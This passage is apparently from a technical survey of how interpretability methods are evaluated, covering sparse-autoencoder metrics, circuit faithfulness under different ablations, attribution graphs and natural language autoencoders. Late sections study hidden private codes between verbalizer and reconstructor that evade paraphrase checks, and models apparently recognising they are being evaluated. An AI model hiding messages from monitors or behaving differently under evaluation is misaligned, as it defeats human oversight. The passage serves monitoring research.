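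In this example, mixing lowers the error whenever A and B occur together more often than B occurs alone, even if they are uncorrelated. If A occurs on 60% of tokens and B independently on 10%, they occur together on 6% and B occurs alone on 4%, so mixing still lowers the error. Mencattini and colleagues also emphasize joint occurrence rather than correlation, and conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or error requires different training data rather than a better design. The exact result applies to SAEs with too few features or active slots. They also simulated 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the concepts can't all be perpendicular, and found the same tradeoff between polysemanticity, L0 and error.

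### Auditing the interpretability metrics

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers use substitutes for $P$. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine from SAEBench. They compared pairs of SAEs in which the first had an L0 and an error no higher than the second's. If the tradeoff holds, the first should be more polysemantic. They counted how often each metric ranked the pair in the opposite order, which a random metric would do half the time.

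For TopK SAEs on Gemma, the best metric was sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can identify a concept. It gave the opposite order in 35% of pairs. Automated interpretability was the worst, at 89%. In this method, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. For ReLU SAEs, the figures rose to 71% and 99%.

This is weaker evidence against the metrics than it seems, because the theorem describes the best possible SAE within each pair of limits, not every trained SAE. In each pair of SAEs, one uses at least as many features as the other and still has at least as much error, perhaps because it has a smaller dictionary or was trained for less time. Its features could easily be worse too, and a metric that correctly detected this would fail the test. The audit does show that the nine metrics disagree, so they can't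 all be measuring the same thing.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

A more direct test is to build artificial activations from known features and see whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature was present with a probability of 0.625%, so an average activation contained 20 features. The SAEs had the right dictionary size and L0. A true feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was more than 0.8.

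The test covered TopK and three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a whole batch, so the number of active features can vary between activations. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. These three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the activations contained enough information to find the features.

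Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. The data allow many such solutions. With 20 random directions present at once in 100 dimensions, chance overlap alone would give several dozen absent features a score as high as a typical present one, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well from the wrong features.

In a second, more realistic setting, the features' probabilities ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Under this distribution, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%, so more than half of the dictionary could be wrong with hardly any effect on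 the reconstruction error.

The features in both settings occurred independently, unlike concepts in text. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK with 20 active features explained 90% of the variance and BatchTopK with 100 explained 89%, but the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest learned direction was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

### Random baselines on real models

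Planted features can't show what happens on real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with parts that they had fixed at random values. If a metric measures what an SAE has learned, a normal SAE should do much better than these:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random starting point.
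- A frozen encoder keeps its random templates, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probing column gives the accuracy of a one-feature probe, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test swaps parts of the code to change one fact, such as moving Paris to Japan, and checks whether other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

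| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on current metrics don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

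The conclusion is sound, but saying that random baselines match trained SAEs would overstate it, because no single baseline matched them on every measure. The frozen decoder came closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and they were significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three seeds each.

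The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction that training moves it towards. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the 0.8 limit allows a lot of learning. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of 0.31. Under that limit, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the probing score to 0.64, but the editing score was still 0.68, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' doubts about the editing test.

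When the decoder is frozen, the encoder still learns when each feature should be active, so a feature can respond to a sensible set of texts even though its direction is arbitrary. A high interpretability score for such a feature is valid as a measure of the texts that activate it, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the feature's direction.

### Features with hidden gaps

A feature can also look right in every example a person reads and still fail to activate where it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature, from a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, that activates on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" activates instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. The paper calls this "feature absorption".

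Training for sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one. Using a separate feature for each direction to represent "short" requires both at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at strength 1.41, with one active feature instead of two. The same pressure turns "animal" into "animal other than a bird". Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss when one concept always implies another, and they observed it in a toy SAE with four planted features.

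In Gemma, the "short" feature's direction overlaps with "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's does. But the "short" feature is about five times as strong on the token "short", so it contributes a similar amount. In a causal test, removing only the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction left the feature with no significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

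Absorption leaves the copy intact, so neither squared error nor the splice test can detect it. Reading the texts that most strongly activate a feature doesn't reveal it either, because the gaps are in texts where the feature fails to activate. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only when the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

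A feature for deception could therefore be silent on one particular kind of lie without giving any sign of it.

### The wrong number of active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0 too low damages the features an SAE learns, although researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between shorter codes and more accurate reconstructions. They planted five features, of which two were present on average, and made one correlate with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE with the correct features but limited its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from them, mixing part of the correlated feature into each of the other four.

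Negative correlations caused the same damage with the opposite sign. For example, a feature for French poetry might acquire a negative component of Harry Potter because the two rarely occur together.

A larger test used 50 planted features, with an average of 11 present, and limited L0 to 5. Under that limit, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 even though it mixed features together, while a dictionary of the exact true features had an error of 4.88. Anyone comparing the two at equal L0, the standard way to judge SAE reconstructions fairly, would therefore have chosen the trained SAE over the correct dictionary. The comparison still shows which SAE is the better codec at that L0, but that SAE may have less accurate features.

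Setting L0 too high also mixed features, though many stayed correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a suitable L0 without knowing the true features by measuring how strongly feature directions match arbitrary activations. Most features in a clean dictionary are unrelated to a given token and match it weakly, whereas mixed features contain pieces of many concepts and so match almost any token. In the toy data, the match was weakest at the true L0.

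In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the matches rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But the curves were less clear than in the toy data. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, so there may be no single correct L0 for a whole dictionary.

### Different features from different seeds

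If an SAE found the network's own concepts, retraining it should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder template and its decoder direction were both matched to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

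By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia-160M with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them, and two for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, an average of about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on feature strengths shared a larger fraction of their features than TopK SAEs did. Massive activations explain the instability of only about 1% of a dictionary's features.

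Many of the features found in only one SAE were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Later work makes the instability look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. The unstable features change from run to run, but together they occupy much the same region of activation space. If a network represents something in a plane, for example, many pairs of directions describe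 that plane equally well, and each run may settle on a different pair. The region is then a real property of the network, but the individual features depend partly on chance in training.

Stability also depends on L0. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method suggests an L0 of around 200 for the models they tested. The best value depends on the model and layer, so these results don't necessarily conflict, but someone who tunes L0 by one criterion should check the other.

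Retraining a large SAE several times takes a lot of compute. In the same study, six statistics of each feature from a single run could often predict its stability. The prediction ranked a stable feature above an unstable one in about 87% of comparisons.

A feature that recurs across runs isn't necessarily correct. The runs share a training objective, so they can all produce the same error. Absorption, for example, lowers the loss whatever the seed.

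### Checks without a list of true concepts

The simplest check is whether the texts that activate a feature have anything in common. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show a person or a language model five texts, four of which activate a feature, and ask for the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The human judges, who were the researchers themselves, averaged 64% on 105 features from SmolLM2, a small language model, and 78% when the examples came from each feature's strongest activations. About one feature in seven scored below 30%. Scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores.

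An average over features can hide low scores among the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ranked features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the code's total strength. They then gave a language model a description of each feature and asked it to order three texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it was not significant for gated or JumpReLU SAEs.

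Duplication was a clearer problem. Features in the most dominant quarter typically had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature. Two features count as near-duplicates if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active on the same token, so a reader would think they represented separate concepts. But adding either feature's direction to the model's activations changed its output in almost the same way.

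Each check depends on an assumption that it can't test:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out test | Features with no visible theme | A theme that people can see is one the network uses |
| Near-duplicate directions | One concept divided among several features | Similar directions have similar effects |
| Match with arbitrary activations | An L0 that is too low | Concepts are nearly perpendicular and seldom present |
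| Retraining with new seeds | Features that depend on chance | Different runs don't share the same mistakes |
| Frozen baselines | Metrics that reward random features | The baseline can't learn the real features |
| Planted features | Failure to recover the truth | Artificial data resemble real activations |
| Labelled examples of one concept | Gaps and false alarms | The labels are right and cover the cases that matter |

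Labelled examples are the most useful of these for someone who plans to rely on one feature. Suppose the feature appears to detect requests for help with explosives. The person can collect a varied set of such requests, count those that don't activate the feature, and check which other features they activate. If a narrower feature, perhaps for fireworks, is active on the missed requests, setting it to zero will show whether the model relies on it there. The person should then monitor both features. If a probe on the original activations detects the missed requests and no small group of features does, the probe is safer.

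## Scoring circuits and written explanations

Setting a feature to zero shows whether the model relies on it. Researchers use much the same method to test larger explanations, such as the claim that a few words of the input decided an answer or that a dozen components carry out a task. Distortion scores such as PSNR and FVU compare an original with its copy. Faithfulness scores compare the model's behaviour with what the explanation implies, usually after researchers change the input or the network. These scores therefore depend on which change researchers make as well as how they measure the difference.

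### Keeping or removing what an explanation names

Suppose a model gives the film review "The acting is superb" a 90% probability of being positive, and an explanation lists "superb" as the reason. Sufficiency is how far that probability falls when the input contains only the listed words. If "superb" alone gets 85%, sufficiency is 0.05, and lower values are better. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when the listed words are removed. If "The acting is" gets 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.60, and higher values are better. DeYoung and colleagues used these definitions in ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text classifiers.

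The two scores can disagree. If the review goes on "and the script is brilliant", either adjective alone may be enough for a positive verdict. Deleting "superb" then changes little, so comprehensiveness is close to zero even though the model uses the word.

Networks have similar redundancy. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task mentioned earlier. Some SAE features responded strongly to particular names. Removing one reduced the model's preference for the matching name by about 0.7 logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities), compared with an average preference of 3.73. But the model was still correct on 98% of prompts when 15 of these features were removed together, so they contributed to the answer without being necessary for it.

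### Infidelity

Many explanations give each part of the input a weight instead of just naming the parts that matter. Yeh and colleagues proposed a score for these in 2019, called infidelity. If $\phi$ lists the weights and $f$ is the model's output, then

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\big(u^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x-u))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $u$ is a random amount subtracted from the input. The first term is the fall in output that the weights predict, and the second is the actual fall. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the two. PSNR also uses a mean squared error, but to compare a copy with its original.

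The best explanation depends on which perturbations the researcher chooses. Suppose the output is the product of two inputs, $f(x) = x_1x_2$, and both inputs are 1.

| Perturbation | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by weights (1, 1) | Fall predicted by weights (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce both inputs by 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Set both inputs to zero | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The weights (1, 1) are nearly perfect for small changes but badly wrong for deletion, and the reverse is true of the weights (½, ½). An infidelity score is incomplete without the distribution of perturbations used to compute it, just as a PSNR is incomplete without its peak value.

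### Circuit faithfulness

A circuit is a set of a model's components, often with the connections between them, that supposedly does most of the work on one task. To test it, researchers ablate everything else, which means replacing the outputs of those components with values that carry no information about the current prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a common definition of the resulting score:

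$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of performance averaged over many prompts, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. $M$ is the intact model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit left working, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. The formula has the same form as loss recovered, so a mediocre circuit can score well if the fully ablated model performs very badly. The paper also measures completeness by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest intact. On that test, a perfect circuit scores 0.

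| Score | Reference | Perturbation | Quantity compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | The original picture | None | Pixel values |
| Sufficiency | Output on the full input | Delete what the explanation leaves out | Probability of the original answer |
| Comprehensiveness | Output on the full input | Delete what the explanation names | Probability of the original answer |
| Infidelity | Output on the full input | Random changes from a chosen distribution | Predicted and actual change in output |
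| Circuit faithfulness | The intact model, with the fully ablated model as zero | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Performance on the task |

The way scores are averaged across prompts can also change the result. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a run on a corrupted prompt, restores the circuit's connections from a clean run, and measures how much of the performance gap between the two runs this closes. It computes this ratio for each pair of prompts, averages the ratios, and accepts the smallest circuit whose average reaches 85%. If a circuit closes 9 points of a 10-point gap on one pair and 0.1 points of a 1-point gap on another, the average of the two ratios is 50%, but dividing the total points closed by the total gap, as in the formula above, gives 83%.

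Munigety restored a single attention head in GPT-2 and recovered 102% of the gap. One head can recover more than the whole gap because other heads make the right answer less likely, so the scores of individual heads can't be read as shares that add up to 100%.

### One circuit with two scores

The choice of replacement value can decide whether a circuit passes. Suppose a model's preference for the right answer is

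$$m = \max(0,\; a + b - 5)$$

where the circuit supplies $a$ and a component outside it supplies $b$. On the test prompts $a = 4$ and $b = 5$, so the intact model scores 4. In the reference text used to compute averages, $a$ varies around 0 and $b$ is always 5.

| Everything outside the circuit becomes | Value of $b$ | Circuit's score | Fully ablated score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its average (mean ablation) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
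| Zero (zero ablation) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The outside component only cancels a constant. Mean ablation preserves this cancellation, so it tests whether the circuit carries everything that varies between prompts. Zero ablation removes the cancellation and gives the circuit an input it never receives in normal use. The mean-ablation score can support a claim that the circuit distinguishes one prompt from another, but anyone who claims that the circuit can do the task alone has to explain the zero-ablation score.

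*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Other options include resampling, which uses the component's output on a different prompt, and optimal ablation, which uses the constant that harms the model's performance least.

### How much the choice matters in practice

In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed that a circuit's faithfulness score can change substantially with the ablation method, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) recounts. Later work confirms that the ablation method can also affect which circuit researchers choose.

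The most detailed test is by Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They took published circuits for four language-model tasks and swapped components in and out to make many alternatives of equal size. For each pair, they called one circuit better if it more often reproduced the intact model's answers on new prompts. For Greater-Than, where the model must complete a year with a later one, they counted valid completions instead. They then checked how often a faithfulness score based on KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher.

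| Task | Wrong preference under resampling | Under mean ablation | Under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python docstrings | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zero ablation on Greater-Than, the score picked the better circuit slightly less often than a coin toss would. When it preferred the wrong circuit, that circuit was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 points under resampling.

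The comparison gives resampling an advantage, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better. The high figures in the other columns therefore show that ablation methods disagree, not that resampling is right. Even with this advantage, resampling ranked the worse circuit higher in 13–24% of pairs when the candidates came from four automated methods for finding circuits. Some of these errors arise because KL divergence and matching answers are different criteria, as in the earlier example about Australia's capital. Changed inputs to the circuit also contribute. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors, although Geng and colleagues had selected those cases.

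No ablation method was always the worst. When one of the two circuits was the published one for indirect objects, mean ablation ranked the wrong circuit higher in 34% of pairs, and zero ablation did so in 4%.

Backup components also cause trouble because they take over when researchers remove the main ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify these backups in GPT-2 by removing heads one at a time. The resulting ranking had an AUC of 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation. A ranking that accounted for combined removals reached at least 0.94 with all four replacement methods tested.

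The choice of replacement value in an ablation sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to each prompt. Agreement across ablation methods is better evidence than a high score from any single method.

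Researchers have responded by reporting several tests. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, replaces the single score with six kinds of evaluation, including whether the same circuit reappears when the data are resampled. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets, which is reassuring, but a circuit can be far better than random and still omit an important step.

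### Error nodes in attribution graphs

A circuit's score doesn't show which parts are missing, much as FVU doesn't show what content an SAE has missed. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, which keep the missing parts visible. An attribution graph is a diagram of how the input tokens in a single prompt influenced the answer through readable features.

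The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but imitates the outputs of the model's MLP layers instead of copying activations. MLP layers are the parts of the network that process each token separately. Because the imitation is imperfect, the graph includes an error node at each layer and token, representing the real output minus the transcoder's output. With the errors added back and the attention patterns fixed at their original values, the substitute network reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

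Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on these unexplained nodes. Both start by ignoring the signs of the arrows and scaling their weights so that those entering each node add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to input tokens without starting at an error node. The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs and averages the share that doesn't come from errors, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the answer. (This differs from the completeness of a circuit, which involves ablation.)

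Suppose a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In a simplified graph, 80% of the answer's input comes from a "Texas" feature and 20% from an error node. The Texas feature gets half its input from the word "Dallas" and half from another error node.

- The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.
- The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8), or 67%.

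Completeness is higher because it counts the step from Texas to Austin, even though half of what activated Texas is unknown. The graph also shows where the unknown part is, which neither percentage does. A researcher could examine the error at "Dallas" with the methods used for SAE errors. But the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the attention patterns are fixed.

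An exact match on one prompt is also weak evidence that the graph is right, because the error nodes guarantee the match. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the graph primarily explains the substitute network. Intervening on the original model is a stronger test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the Texas feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected from the graph. This prediction would probably have failed if the graph had misdescribed the computation.

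### Explanations written in English

This kind of testing takes considerable work for each prompt. A newer method produces explanations that anyone can read immediately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that encodes activations as English text.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises

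$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\Big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)$ is the verbalizer's distribution over texts. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error. All activations are first scaled to length one, so the score ignores their original lengths.

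This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both parts on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalize the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. Training on the summaries alone gives an explained variance of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. That is an SNR of 4 to 7 dB, which means the reconstruction is still fairly rough.

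As with GPT-2's activations, a text that only repeated the input could score very well even though the reader would learn nothing from it, because the reconstructor could recompute the activation from the repeated input. The verbalizer does sometimes quote its input, but its texts are under 500 tokens and many training inputs are longer, so it cannot copy those in full.

### More information and more false claims

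Explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain, and scores rose for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 explanations on one set of classification questions. A model that could read the original input would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs reveal anything new.

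*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides better evidence that NLA explanations contain new information. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and a writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model guessed more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the original text.

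Informative explanations can still contain false statements. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an explanation of a couplet about a rabbit included the false claim that the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" appeared in the context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or details. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved.

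In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing faults rose as explained variance increased. They also cite an earlier study in which claims became less plausible during normal training, and NLAs with different starting summaries reached similar reconstruction accuracy even though their explanations differed in plausibility.

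Lek and colleagues then tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model that read only the explanations picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97–99% of the time. Yet the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the explanations' claims.

Those percentages overstate how many claims are false about the activation. If a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", an explanation that mentions the plan may be right even though the word has not appeared yet. But many claims are about the input text itself, and these are clearly faulty if the text doesn't support them.

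The training score doesn't reward every true statement. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. Suppose the text correctly states that it points either east or west. A reconstructor that guesses east has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the text, guessing east gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 across the four directions, which also average 2. The statement therefore doesn't improve the score, even though it rules out half of the possibilities.

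The alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards text that helps a network remove noise from the activation. In the example, a noisy activation might seem equally likely to point north or east, and the statement would show which direction is correct. The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

| Model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
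| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as useful overall, so a useful NLA doesn't need quite so many false claims. The remaining rates are still high.

Longer training can also make explanations less useful for some purposes. Bazzani and Mossing trained twelve NLAs on Qwen3-8B and found that scores on every test improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and how the model reached its answers to maths problems. Adding a reward for factual claims during a short final phase made the explanations substantially more accurate, though using it throughout training made them vague.

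### Looking for hidden codes

False claims might help the reconstructor if the two networks have developed a private code. For example, the verbalizer's explanations might name a certain king whenever an activation has some unrelated property. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting explanations without changing their meaning, then measuring explained variance again. Paraphrasing, reordering the points and translating into French caused only small drops, which didn't grow during training. Summarizing caused larger drops, but it also removed information.

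Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a released NLA. When an uninvolved model rewrote an explanation, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% as far as it did when an explanation of a different activation replaced the original.

These tests are good evidence against codes based on word choice or punctuation. They are less informative about codes based on false content, because a faithful paraphrase would keep the false claim. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in all five standard training runs of small NLAs trained on artificial stories and marketplace descriptions, where every fact was known. Dingeto detected them by switching to a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. Changing a coded false claim affected the original reconstructor 53–89% of the time and the independent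 one only 8–23% of the time, while changes to true claims still affected the independent one. Nobody has shown that large NLAs use such codes, but swapping the reconstructor is a more direct test for them than paraphrasing.

### Testing a single sentence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on whether individual claims in an explanation are true. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were noisy, and false claims related to the topic helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones.

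Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The test used a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose average reconstruction score was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In about 96% of cases, the score fell by no more than 0.02, and only about 2% of the changes lowered it by more than 0.05. The true share of claims that affect the score is probably higher, because the test has low sensitivity (it detected a topic known to be present only 28% of the time). Paraphrasing barely affected the score, but hiding the content words ruined it, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the gist.

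Denamganaï reached a similar result by using the reconstructor to pick between explanations. It picked the right explanation over one written for a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the right explanation with one claim made false, it picked correctly 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points. That is close enough to 50% to be chance, although there were only 35 comparisons, all from one NLA. The reconstructor also had an advantage over any human reader, since its choices were scored against the true activation.

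A reconstruction score therefore rates the whole text and is weak evidence for any one sentence in it. Šekrst and Geld likewise argue that good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify an activation, which is possible even if the text describes the activation wrongly.

Anyone who needs to rely on a single sentence of an explanation has to test it separately. They can check claims about the input against the input itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

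Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, but an intervention can help. For the rabbit couplet, the explanation suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning its rhyme. The researchers changed the explanation to describe a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model then stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half the time it used a suitable new rhyme. This experiment supports the claim about planning much better than explained variance does, because it tests a prediction about the original model.

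Even an intervention may not settle what a claim means. For 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and under 1% of ordinary conversations, NLA explanations indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being evaluated. The rate tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary conversations, but object that a state representing artificial wording or a familiar test format would change in the same way. Distinguishing recognition of a test from a response to these features would require prompts that look like tests but that the model has good reason to think are real.
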